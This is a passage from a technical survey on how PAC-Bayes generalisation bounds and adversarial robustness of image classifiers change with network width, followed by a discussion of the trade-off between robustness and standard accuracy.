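Most PAC-Bayes bounds grow with width, even though the test error of wider networks usually stays flat or falls. Weight-norm bounds contain width as an explicit factor, and the norms of the trained weights also change with width. Bounds with a numerically optimised posterior have no such factor, but their KL divergence is a sum over all the weights, and a wider network has more weights.

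### Doubling the width in the three-layer example

The 2017 weight-norm bound grows with width if all norms stay the same, because its main term contains h ln(dh) under the square root, where h is the width and d is the depth. In the earlier three-layer example, the main term was about 1,500 with 1,000 units per layer. Increasing the width to 2,000 units multiplies that term by √(2 × 8.70/8.01), or 1.47, which gives about 2,200.

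The norms will probably change as the width h grows. In an h × h matrix of random Gaussian weights, the squared Frobenius norm is about h/4 times the squared spectral norm, so doubling the width doubles this ratio. If the ratios in the example also double, the main term grows by a factor of about 2.1, to roughly 3,200.

Other bounds respond differently to the same change:

| Bound | Growth, norms unchanged | Growth, ratios doubled |
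|---|---|---|
| 2017 weight-norm bound | × 1.47 | × 2.1 |
| Yi and colleagues, diagonal | × 2 | × 2.8 |
| Yi and colleagues, low-rank | × 1 | × 1.4 |
| Ledent and colleagues, rank-based | × 1.4 | × 2 |
| VC dimension | × 2 | × 2 |

The first figure for the rank-based bound assumes that the rank stays at 100. In the last column the rank has to double as well, because the ratio can't exceed the rank. The robust bound of Xiao and colleagues grows exactly as the 2017 bound does, since the perturbation size doesn't depend on width.

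### How the norms change in trained networks

In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018) trained ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Each network had one hidden layer of 64 to 32,768 units. A layer of 128 units could fit all the training images, but test error kept falling well beyond that width, without weight decay or any other explicit regularisation.

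As width increased, the spectral and Frobenius norms of the hidden layer first fell and then rose, while the distance between the trained and initial weights fell. The norms therefore rose because a wider layer has more random initial weights, not because of training. In small networks, a unit's trained weights were almost at right angles to its initial weights, while in large networks they pointed in nearly the same direction.

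This favours bounds that measure distance from the initial weights, but it doesn't save the 2017 bound. With the initial weights as reference, one of its terms for such a network is

√h × (distance of hidden weights from their initial values) × (spectral norm of output layer)

The product of the last two factors would have to fall as fast as 1/√h to keep this term constant. In the experiments, the whole bound fell with width among the smaller networks and then rose substantially. So did all the other norm-based bounds that Neyshabur and colleagues took from earlier work.

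Their own bound fell with width, up to networks with about 100 million weights. For each unit, it multiplies the distance the incoming weights have moved by the length of the outgoing weights, then adds up the products. Suppose both quantities equal 1/√h for every unit in a network with h units. The sum is then 1 at any width. The PAC-Bayes term multiplies the total distance, which is also 1, by √h, so it grows from 10 at 100 units to 100 at 10,000. In the trained networks, both quantities shrank faster than 1/√h, so the sum fell as width increased.

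This bound uses Rademacher complexity instead of PAC-Bayes and covers only networks with one hidden layer. It is still vacuous by a wide margin, but it shows that a vacuous bound can follow the trend in test error, and that the 2017 bound grows at least partly because it treats each layer as a single block.

### Weights that cost nothing

For a Gaussian prior and posterior with independent weights, each weight contributes

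½ (a² + t² − 1 − ln t²)

nats to the KL divergence. Here a is the distance between the two centres, measured in units of the prior's spread, and t is the posterior's spread divided by the prior's. A weight that stays at the prior has a = 0 and t = 1, so it contributes nothing. If its noise has to shrink to a tenth of the prior's spread, it contributes about 1.8 nats even without moving.

If every weight needed that precision, a layer connecting 1,000 units to 1,000 others would add 1.8 million nats to the KL divergence, and doubling the width would quadruple this. An optimised posterior avoids most of this increase because many weights hardly affect the output. For example, if a hidden unit has 784 incoming weights and one outgoing weight that stays close to zero, the incoming weights don't matter and can remain at the prior. Switching off the unit this way adds about 1.8 nats, whereas giving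 all 785 weights that precision would add about 1,400.

In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, going from 600 to 1,200 units doubled the number of weights but raised the divergence by only 16%. The increase was about 1.4 nats per added unit, each with almost 800 weights. The bound still rose by 1.8 percentage points, while test error hardly changed.

Switching off units keeps the divergence low but can waste capacity. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work on this "over-pruning", which becomes more common as networks get larger. Smaller models that leave less room for it often perform better.

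The posterior can also have fewer free directions from the start. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) restricts each weight matrix to rank r, so the complexity term grows with r times the sum of a layer's input and output dimensions, not with their product. For r = 10 and a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, this factor falls from 1,000,000 to 20,000. With r fixed, doubling the width doubles the factor instead of quadrupling it. According to the paper, such formulas show only how a bound scales, because the constants they leave out can differ by orders of magnitude.

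### When the divergence stops growing

Under some conditions the divergence approaches a limit as the width goes to infinity. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Demystify Optimization and Generalization of Over-parameterized PAC-Bayesian Learning*, study a ReLU network with one hidden layer, whose output is

(1/√h) × Σ vᵣ · ReLU(wᵣ · x)

The output weights vᵣ are fixed at +1 or −1. The prior and posterior cover only the hidden weights wᵣ, and the prior is centred on their random initial values.

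Suppose an input has length 1 and all h units are active on it. Training moves each unit's weights by c/√h along the input, in whichever direction raises the output. Each unit then raises the output by c/h, so together they raise it by c. The squared distance the weights move is h × c²/h, or c². With noise of standard deviation σ, the divergence is c²/(2σ²), which doesn't depend on h because a wider network makes the same change to its output by moving each weight less.

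The neural tangent kernel extends this calculation to a whole training set. It is a matrix with one entry for each pair of training inputs, equal to the inner product of the output's gradients at the two inputs. A large entry means that adjusting the weights for one input also changes the output on the other. For very wide networks, the kernel barely changes during training, and the entry for inputs xᵢ and xⱼ approaches

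Θᵢⱼ = (xᵢ · xⱼ) × probability that a random unit is active on both

Width no longer appears because the kernel is an average over units. Huang and colleagues derive a limit on the divergence after training,

KL ≤ Yᵀ (Θ + (λ/σ²) I)⁻¹ Y / σ²

where Y is the vector of training labels, I is the identity matrix and λ is the weight on the divergence in the training objective. The limit is low when similar inputs, as judged by the kernel, have similar labels.

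An experiment with 128 MNIST images supports the scaling. In networks with three hidden layers of width h, the relative change in the weights shrank as 1/√h in the input and output layers and as 1/h in the hidden ones. The initial weight norms grow as √h and h respectively, so the absolute change stayed roughly constant.

The theorem's condition for training to converge requires networks far wider than practical ones, with a width proportional to at least the sixth power of the number of training examples. For 60,000 examples, this is about 5 × 10²⁸ units, before counting the other factors. The proof also has a gap, because it calculates the training error of the network's average output, while PAC-Bayes requires the average error of the individual noisy networks. The outputs of those networks have a variance of order σ², which does not vanish as the width grows, so the published formula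 is not a valid guarantee for the stochastic network. The error omitted from the proof doesn't increase with width either, so the argument still explains how width can drop out of the divergence.

### Wide networks that ignore the data

A bounded divergence doesn't guarantee a useful bound, because the posterior may have learned nothing. Coker and colleagues prove that this happens under different assumptions. Their networks can have any depth, all the weights are random and independent, and the prior is centred at zero. The posterior maximises the fit to the data minus the KL divergence, a trade-off much like the one in PAC-Bayes training.

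The first part of the proof bounds the divergence. The prior is itself a possible posterior, with a divergence of zero, so the best posterior's divergence can be no larger than its improvement in fit over the prior. This improvement has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the width, although the bound can grow in proportion to the number of training examples.

The second part shows that a limited divergence can't change a wide network's average prediction by much. The result requires an odd activation function, such as tanh, for which reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. With all weights centred at zero, the average output is zero. To change it, the posterior has to move the centres of weights in both the hidden layer and the output layer. For one hidden layer, and an input whose squared length equals its number of dimensions, the average output moves by at most

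0.94 × KL/√h

With a divergence of 100 nats, the limit is 0.94 for 10,000 units and 0.094 for a million. As width goes to infinity, the best posterior's average predictions converge to the prior's. For regression with Gaussian noise, the divergence also goes to zero.

The effect appeared at much smaller widths than the theory requires. On a data set of two points with targets −1 and +1, the average prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior's once the network had more than 1,000 units. On several small regression tasks, tanh networks fitted the data worse as they got wider.

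ReLU is not an odd function, and Coker and colleagues construct a data set on which a very wide ReLU network does learn. In their other experiments, ReLU networks also fitted the data less well as width increased, but it was unclear whether the predictions were approaching the prior's. García-Pérez and colleagues saw a similar failure on CIFAR-10, where the optimiser returned larger models' posteriors to the prior.

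The result is compatible with the kernel calculation because their starting points differ. In the network of Huang and colleagues, the output weights are +1 or −1 and the hidden weights have varied random centres, so tiny shifts in many units add up. When every centre is zero and the activation function is odd, such shifts have no average response to adjust. A prior centred on the random initial weights, such as Dziugaite and Roy's, is closer to the first case, which is another reason to prefer it to a prior centred at zero.

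### Comparing functions instead of weights

Many weight settings compute the same function, and a wider network usually has more of them. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) therefore defines the prior and posterior over functions rather than weights. Merging equivalent weight settings cannot raise the KL divergence.

Their bound depends on P(S), the probability that a network with random weights labels all n training examples correctly. This quantity is called the marginal likelihood. The bound applies to two-class problems and to a network drawn from the prior on condition that it makes no training errors. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and 1 − γ over the draw of the network,

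−ln(1 − error on new data) < [ ln(1/P(S)) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ] / (n − 1)

For example, take 10,000 training examples, δ = γ = 0.05 and P(S) = e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The right-hand side is then 0.102, which limits the error to 9.7%. Independent coin tosses would guess all the labels correctly with a probability of about e⁻⁶⁹³¹, so this prior would have to make the true labelling about e⁵⁹³¹ times more likely than coin tosses do.

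Width has no direct role in this formula. Adding weights changes the bound only if it changes how likely the network is to compute each function. Valle-Pérez and Louis can't calculate how large that change is, because they estimate P(S) in the limit of infinite width, where random networks behave like a Gaussian process. Networks of the same design therefore get the same bound at every finite width. They note that the theorem might capture differences between widths if someone could compute P(S) for finite networks.

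The bound was still non-vacuous across 19 architectures and five image data sets, and it mostly followed the differences in test error between data sets, training-set sizes and architectures. But the theorem covers exact sampling from the restricted prior, not ordinary training, and the method for estimating P(S) adds errors of unknown size. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that the bound misses smaller effects, such as those of the optimiser's settings. The bound also doesn't rise with test error when researchers deliberately steer training towards a worse solution, because P(S) stays the same.

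*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* reports MNIST bounds between 8.8% and 9.4% for networks with 7,850 to 4.2 million weights. It places the prior on data distributions instead of weights. This prior is a Dirichlet process, which is a random distribution over possible data. Training converts each data distribution into weights, so the divergence between prior and posterior is no larger over weights than over data distributions.

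The divergence between the Dirichlet posterior and the prior is hard to calculate. With a continuous base distribution, the posterior gives positive probability to the exact training images while the prior gives them none, so the divergence is infinite. Dividing the images into a finite number of cells gives a finite value, but grouping can only lower a divergence. The lower value is an upper bound on the divergence between wethe distributions over weights only if training uses nothing about an image except its cell, and ordinary training uses the image itself. The reported figures are therefore not good evidence that a valid bound can ignore width.

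### Ranking networks of different widths

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested how well bounds and related measures rank 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The networks covered every combination of three values for each of seven settings, including width. Training stopped at the same cross-entropy loss for all networks, so that differences in training loss would not reveal the correct ranking.

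They compared networks that differed only in width and calculated Kendall's rank correlation between each measure and the generalisation gap. The correlation is 1 if the measure always ranks the gaps correctly, 0 if it does no better than chance, and −1 if it always reverses the order. The last column converts this correlation into the share of pairs ranked correctly, ignoring ties.

| Measure | Correlation across widths | Pairs ranked correctly |
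|---|---|---|
| Bound with product of spectral norms | −0.240 | 38% |
| Number of weights | −0.171 | 41% |
| PAC-Bayes bound | −0.086 | 46% |
| PAC-Bayes bound for worst-case weight changes | 0.185 | 59% |
| Sensitivity to random weight noise | 0.195 | 60% |
| Sensitivity to worst-case weight changes | 0.269 | 63% |
| True gap plus random error of 2 points | 0.360 | 68% |

The number of weights always ranks the wider network as more complex, so its negative score means the wider network had the smaller gap in most pairs (about 59%). The spectral-norm bound ranked pairs wrongly even more often.

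The PAC-Bayes bound in the table uses the norm of the weights divided by the amount of noise they tolerate, and it did slightly worse than chance. The sensitivity measures, which are not bounds, leave out the norm and make the noise on each weight proportional to that weight. They did better than chance, which suggests that noise tolerance contains some information about width that the norm in the bound obscures.

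None of these correlations is high, partly because the gaps were so similar. Even someone who knew each true gap to within a random error of about 2 percentage points would rank only 68% of the pairs correctly. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the spectral-norm bound ranks widths badly than that the sensitivity measures rank them well.

The problem with width is not visible in averages over all seven settings. The PAC-Bayes bound scored 0.360 overall, mainly because it handled learning rate, weight decay, depth and batch size much better than width. The worst-case version scored 0.398. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats even these overall scores as a sign of limited explanatory power.

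An average correlation can also hide comparisons in which a measure fails completely. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) therefore looked at each measure's worst result across many experimental settings and found that no measure was reliable in all of them. The hidden failures were mostly in small networks, such as those with two layers and a width of 8. According to Valle-Pérez and Louis, some PAC-Bayes and sharpness measures in that work correlated well on average with the generalisation gap when width and depth varied, but all of them failed in a significant number of experiments.

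More recent bounds still grow with width, but more slowly. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) converts a guarantee for a stochastic network into one for a fixed network by using the first and second derivatives of the network with respect to its weights. As width increased, test error stayed essentially constant, but both the new bound and an earlier margin bound increased. The earlier bound grew as width to the power 0.759 with a learning rate of 0.01 (69% per doubling of width) and to the power 0.457 with a rate of 0.05 (37% per doubling), so its growth depends on how the network was trained. The new bound grew more slowly at both learning rates, apparently because the derivatives measured on the training data increased less with width than the other terms did.

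## Are wider networks more robust, and does the gap to the bound widen?

Adversarially trained networks usually become more robust as they get wider, but the gain from each doubling soon becomes small. For the large image classifiers that researchers normally test, doubling the width lowers measured robust error by one or two percentage points. The weight-norm bound on robust error rises with width, so the gap between them widens.

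### Networks too small to train

Mądry and colleagues started with an MNIST network that had two convolutional layers with 2 and 4 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 64 units, and kept doubling its width. They trained each version against PGD, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest networks gave every image the same label, although they could become accurate when trained on unaltered digits.

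In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) read approximate figures off the published plot. Measured robust error fell abruptly from about 90% to about 10% at four times the original width (around 200,000 weights), and reached about 5% at around 3 million weights.

Mądry and colleagues explain this by the shape of the boundary between classes. A straight line may separate two groups of points but cut through the squares of permitted perturbations around them. Separating the squares can require a much more complicated boundary, which a small network can't represent.

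### Doubling the width of a large network

On CIFAR-10, most such experiments use WideResNets, which are ResNets with most channel counts multiplied by a "widen factor". A WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic version. The table shows measured robust errors from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The attack combined AutoAttack with another method that targets each wrong class in turn. The last three columns are for networks also trained on 500,000 extra photographs, labelled by another classifier.

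| Layers | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 | Width 10, extra images | Width 15, extra images | Width 20, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 49.2% | 48.2% | 48.2% | 41.6% | 40.2% | 40.1% |
| 34 | 48.8% | 48.9% | 47.1% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.1% |
| 40 | 48.1% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 40.5% | 39.6% | 39.0% |
| 46 | 48.0% | 47.3% | 46.8% | 40.6% | 39.4% | 38.9% |

Doubling the width from 10 to 20 lowered robust error at every depth, by 1.0 to 1.7 points without the extra images and 1.5 to 2.4 points with them. This is a modest improvement for about four times as many weights. Adding the extra images lowered robust error by 7 to 9 points at the same network size. Smaller increases in width did not always help, and some differences were no larger than the variation between training runs.

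Depth could also be a better use of the same computing time than width. A network with 46 layers and width 15 took about as long to train as one with 28 layers and width 20, but its robust error was 1.0 point lower without the extra images and 0.7 points lower with them.

### More accurate, but not more stable

A network classifies an image robustly if its prediction is correct and no permitted perturbation changes that prediction. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, measured these two conditions separately and called the share of images that meet the second "perturbation stability". A network that labels every image "cat" has perfect stability, even though it misclassifies every image that isn't of a cat.

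The networks are 34-layer WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, using different weights λ on its penalty for unstable predictions. The table shows results under 20-step PGD at 8/255, first with the usual λ = 6 and then with the λ that gave the lowest robust error for each width.

| Width | λ | Test error | Images whose prediction the attack changed | Measured robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
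| 1 | 6 | 23.7% | 30.7% | 52.2% |
| 5 | 6 | 15.6% | 31.7% | 45.6% |
| 10 | 6 | 15.1% | 32.8% | 45.8% |
| 1 | 9 | 26.2% | 28.1% | 52.0% |
| 5 | 12 | 18.4% | 28.0% | 44.4% |
| 10 | 18 | 17.8% | 28.0% | 43.6% |

With λ fixed at 6, the wider networks had lower test error but were less stable, and the two effects roughly cancelled between widths 5 and 10. Wider networks needed a larger λ. With the best λ for each width, the attack changed the prediction on about 28% of images at all three widths, and robust error fell by 8.4 points from width 1 to width 10, the same as test error. The wider networks were therefore more robust only because they were more accurate.

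Many researchers had tuned λ on a small network and reused it on a larger one. At width 10, raising λ from 6 to 18 lowered robust error by about 2.3 points, whereas widening a well-tuned network from width 5 to 10 lowered it by 0.8 points. Comparing widths at a fixed λ can therefore underestimate how robust the wider network could be. Wu and colleagues also developed a method that adjusts λ automatically during training. With this method and extra unlabelled images, doubling the width of a 28-layer network lowered robust error under AutoAttack from 40.0% to 38.2%.

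They attribute the loss of stability to the local Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which the loss can change within the permitted perturbations. For a fully connected network of width m and depth H, they prove that this rate is at most of order √(mH). This upper limit grows with width, but the actual rate may not. The proof also covers only tiny perturbations. For three layers of 1,000 units, the perturbation can be no larger than a small constant divided by about 240,000. Their measurements are better evidence, since the largest loss gradients they found during attacks on WideResNets increased with width.

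### Width, data and computing power

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights. The networks differed in both width and depth, and the training sets contained 5 million to 100 million computer-generated images in the style of CIFAR-10. For images of a given quality, the researchers fitted the loss with

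loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Widening a network reduces only the first term. Once that term is small, almost all of the remaining loss comes from limited data and from E, which no amount of scaling removes.

With high-quality images, the best way to use a larger computing budget is to increase the number of weights, N, and the number of images, D, at about the same rate, so four times as much computing power calls for roughly twice as many of each. The leading network before this study had 267 million weights, which was too many for its budget by this standard. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same budget to train a network with 79 million weights. Its robust error under AutoAttack was 28.4%, compared with 29.3% for the larger network.

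Their best network has 94 layers and a widen factor of 16, and they trained it on 500 million images. Its robust error of 26.3% is still the lowest in the CIFAR-10 ranking given earlier. The fitted formula predicts that robust error will level off near 10%, even with perfect training images and unlimited computing power.

Part of the reason may be that some attacks change what the image shows. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 altered images that fooled the best network. Their average error on the attacked test set was 9.5%, assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly. In some of the altered images, they clearly saw an object of the wrong class. Robust error still counts such an image as a mistake, so widening the network can't solve this problem. The two estimates agree, which is suggestive, but three people from one team are a small sample, and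 the formula extrapolates far beyond the networks the team trained.

### Evidence from other tests

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports experiments in which widening the layers helped against gradient-based attacks but not against the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which solves an optimisation problem to find a harmful change. The paper concludes that greater capacity does not bring real robustness. Later results do not support such a general conclusion. When Wu and colleagues used a CW attack on their CIFAR-10 networks, the lowest robust error fell from 55.1% at width 1 to 46.7% at width 5 and 45.4% at width 10.

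Certified robustness also improved with width, up to eight times the basic width. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) trained MNIST networks to be provably robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Certified error was 6.5% at the basic width and fell to 5.5%, 4.9% and 4.8% at two, four and eight times that width, then rose to 5.3% at sixteen times. These figures come from proofs, so a weak attack can't explain the improvement.

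In *Concave Certificates*, Chu (2026) found that the robust generalisation gap did not grow sharply as networks became wider or deeper. The experiments used 1,000 MNIST training images and a network with convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters, a fully connected layer of 1,024 units and an output layer of 10. Chu varied the depth from 2 to 6 layers and compared widths of 512, 1,024 and a third value that the figure's caption misprints. Chu trained the networks against one-step attacks limited in the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm, where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. The reported gap is the difference between training and test accuracy, averaged over ten runs for each perturbation size.

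This is weak evidence about robust error. A one-step attack misses many harmful perturbations, and Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large one-step perturbations can overfit to them without becoming robust to PGD. The range of widths is also narrow. Finally, the gap can be stable even when error is high on both sets.

Chu also proves a bound on the generalisation gap with no explicit width factor, but it improves very slowly with more data, in proportion to N^(−1/n) for N examples with n pixels each. For MNIST, with 784 pixels, halving this factor would take about 10²³⁶ times as many images. The bound still depends on the weight norms, which can change with width.

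### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke give a theoretical reason why a robust network might need many weights. Their "law of robustness" concerns a function's Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. Consider functions with p adjustable parameters and n training examples in d dimensions. The law states that, with high probability, every such function that fits the training labels more closely than the noise level has

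L ≥ c · √(nd/p)

Here c depends on the noise and on how far the training error lies below the noise level, and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. For MNIST, n is 60,000 and d is 784. With 60,000 parameters the square root is 28, and it falls to 1 at about 47 million parameters. Fitting the data smoothly can therefore require d times as many parameters as just fitting them.

The proof combines isoperimetry with a count of the available functions. Isoperimetry means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property. Suppose half the labels are +1 and half are −1, chosen at random. A function with a small L is rarely near both +1 and −1, so the probability that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). With M functions to choose from, the probability that any of them fits is at most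 about M exp(−nd/L²). A good fit is therefore likely only if ln M is at least about nd/L², and for p parameters of limited size, ln M is roughly proportional to p.

The number of parameters is close to the minimum possible. For points on a sphere, Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth function that fits every label by placing a small bump at each training point. Storing the positions and labels takes n(d + 1) parameters.

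They also compare the law with the MNIST experiment of Mądry and colleagues, but call this comparison highly speculative. Digit images have 784 pixels but vary in far fewer independent ways. If their effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law requires roughly 1 million to 10 million parameters, while robust networks appeared in the experiment at between 200,000 and 3 million. The law also concerns training error and ℓ2 smoothness, whereas the experiment measured error on new images under ℓ∞ attacks.

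More parameters make a smooth fit possible, but they don't ensure that training finds one. The law is therefore compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that wider networks had larger local Lipschitz constants. It doesn't cover networks that don't fit the noise in their training labels. Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network, which leads the robustness ranking, probably has around 360 million weights, judging by the size of their 82-layer network. That is fewer than the 500 million images it was trained on.

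### Why the theories disagree about width

The required number of parameters depends heavily on the isoperimetry assumption. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and obtains a lower bound on L of order √(n/p), without the factor d. For such general data, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. This doesn't contradict the original law, because a bound that must hold for every distribution can't use the special geometry of Gaussian or spherical data.

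Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, study average robustness instead of the worst case. They prove that width reduces robustness when the network has too few parameters for its data and improves it when the network has more than enough. The effect of depth depends on which standard rule sets the scale of the random initial weights. In "lazy" training, where the weights barely move from their initial values, depth helps with LeCun initialisation but hurts with He or neural-tangent-kernel initialisation. They also show that width can improve the robustness of a two-layer ReLU network outside the lazy regime.

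Wu and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about width, but they bounded the worst-case gradient near an input. Average robustness can improve while a few perturbations remain harmful, so the improvement need not lower robust error.

Bubeck and Sellke left the relation between their law and robust generalisation as an open problem, which *Does Order Matter* takes up for squared loss. Suppose a function fits noisy training labels closely and changes slowly. Its loss on the training set then stays low even under small perturbations. On new data, however, its loss can't fall below the noise level, so a robust generalisation gap must exist. With noise σ², an ordinary training loss of R and perturbations of size ρ, the gap is at least

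σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

For example, if σ² is 0.04, R is 0.01 and Lρ is 0.05, the gap is at least 0.0175. If Lρ is 0.1 or more, the formula no longer guarantees any gap, because perturbations may also raise the training loss to the noise level. A smaller gap in this formula does not mean a more robust function.

The paper then derives lower limits on L. For the whole class of functions, the limit grows as n^(1/d), as it does without perturbations. For functions with low loss, it also depends on ρ. But setting ρ to zero in the same inequality gives an equally high or higher limit for the same function, so this dependence comes from the proof. Neither result includes the number of parameters, and *Does Order Matter* notes that including it requires a further assumption such as isoperimetry. The results therefore don't show whether a wider network generalises better under attack.

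### Bound and measured error together

None of the studies above both computes a PAC-Bayes bound and measures robust error on the same networks at several widths, so the following table is inferred from separate experiments and formulas. It assumes adversarial training with settings suited to each width.

| Kind of bound | Bound as width grows | Robust error as width grows | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
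| Weight-norm bound of Xiao and colleagues | Rises, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1 per doubling in the three-layer example | Falls, then levels off | Widens |
| Optimised posterior with a data-free prior | Probably rises slowly | Probably falls | Probably widens |
| Smoothed network with a learned prior, as in Mustafa and colleagues | Unknown, possibly almost flat | Unknown | Unknown |
| Kernel-based limit of Huang and colleagues | Divergence levels off, but there is no robust version | Probably falls | Unknown |

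The first row is the most certain. If the norms and margins stayed the same, doubling the width would add about 28 billion to the robust bound of about 60 billion for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. The measured robust error might change by 0.02, or 2 percentage points. When a bound is this large, the gap between it and the measured error is almost equal to the bound itself, so the effect of width on robustness barely changes the gap.

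The second row relies on Dziugaite and Roy's bound on ordinary error for digits, which rises slowly with width. That slow rise may apply only to easy tasks, since data-free priors failed for Mustafa and colleagues on CIFAR-10. With learned priors, their bounds were about equally close to the training certificates for a smaller and a much larger network. But the two networks also differed in design and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate width.

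The answer can also change if we compare a bound on the robust generalisation gap with the measured gap. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks fitted their adversarial training examples better. If widening a network lowered its robust training error from 30% to 20% and its robust test error from 48% to 46%, the gap would grow from 18 to 26 points even though the network became more robust. A bound on the gap that rose with width would then change in the same direction as the measured gap.

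A direct test would be to train smoothed networks of one design at several widths, then compute the PAC-Bayes bound for each network and measure its robustness under attack. Based on the time per network that Mustafa and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10, five widths would take roughly a week, not counting the time to tune the settings for each width.

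## Does robustness cost standard accuracy?

With current training methods, making a network more robust lowers its standard accuracy. Adversarially trained networks misclassify more unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same design, by roughly 4 to 14 percentage points on average in the four main rankings. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is avoidable. In some artificial tasks, a classifier can't be both highly accurate and robust, but there is no convincing evidence that this is true for photographs.

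### A task that forces a choice

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. For example, the strong feature might equal the label 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise, while each of 10,000 weak features is Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label.

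A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to 0.01 but leaves the mean at 0.03, so the average has the wrong sign only if the noise is at least three standard deviations in the wrong direction. A classifier that uses the average is right 99.87% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. Shifting all the weak features against the label moves their average from 0.03 to −0.03 for an example labelled +1, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The same attack moves a strong feature of 1 only to 0.94, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy under attack.

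The theorem covers every possible classifier. If the strong feature is right with probability p, and the attacker can shift each feature by at least twice the weak features' mean, then

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1−p) × test error

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 1% test error therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy. At 5% test error the limit rises to 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves.

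After the attack, the weak features of examples labelled +1 look exactly like those of unaltered examples labelled −1. Only the strong feature still differs. It equals +1 in 95% of the attacked examples and 5% of the unaltered ones. A classifier that answers +1 on inputs with these weak features is right on the attacked examples but wrong on the unaltered ones. No combination of features is more than 19 times as common among the attacked examples as among the unaltered ones, so robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the test error.

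More training data can't remove this limit, because it comes from the distribution. Ordinary training also leads to the fragile solution. Tsipras and colleagues prove that when the weak features' mean is at least 0.04, a linear support vector machine trained in the standard way has an accuracy above 99% on unaltered examples and below 1% under attack. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the strong feature instead.

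Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, finds a similar trade-off for simplified Transformers that learn each new task from labelled examples in their input. It remains even with infinitely many training tasks and examples. For independent Gaussian features, the best robust classifier gives each feature a weight of

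mean / (variance + τ)

where τ is zero without an attack and grows with the attacker's strength. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.0025. Without an attack, the best weights are in the ratio 1 to 40, and accuracy is 98.7%. An ℓ2 attack of size 0.1 reduces this to 67.2%. The best weights against that attack are in the ratio 1 to 2.7, which gives 89.5% without the attack and 83.5% with it. If both features had the same variance, one classifier would be best in both cases, so the trade-off depends on the data.

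### Test error plus boundary error

Robust error has two parts. Some images are wrong before any attack, and others are right but lie so close to the decision boundary that a permitted perturbation can push them across. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the share of images in the latter group the boundary error:

robust error = test error + boundary error

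The leading CIFAR-10 network has a measured robust error of 26.3%, which consists of a test error of 6.3% and a measured boundary error of 20.0%.

Reducing test error can increase robust error. Zhang and colleagues divide the line from 0 to 1 into intervals of length ε and alternate the labels from one interval to the next. A classifier that labels every interval correctly has no test error, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label has no boundary, and its test error and robust error are both 50%.

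TRADES, the training method mentioned earlier, is based on this split. For each image x with label y, it minimises

L(f(x), y) + λ · max L(f(x), f(x′))

where f(x) is the network's output, L is the cross-entropy loss and x′ ranges over the permitted versions of x. The term on the left rewards correct predictions on unaltered images. The other term penalises the largest disagreement between the predictions for the unaltered and altered images. (Zhang and colleagues write the weight λ as 1/λ.) The search for x′ has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the disagreement has zero gradient at the image itself. The penalty doesn't use the label, so TRADES can also learn from unlabelled images.

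The table shows a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, attacked with 20-step PGD at about 8/255.

| Penalty weight λ | Test error | Measured robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 73.5% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 55.3% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 51.8% |
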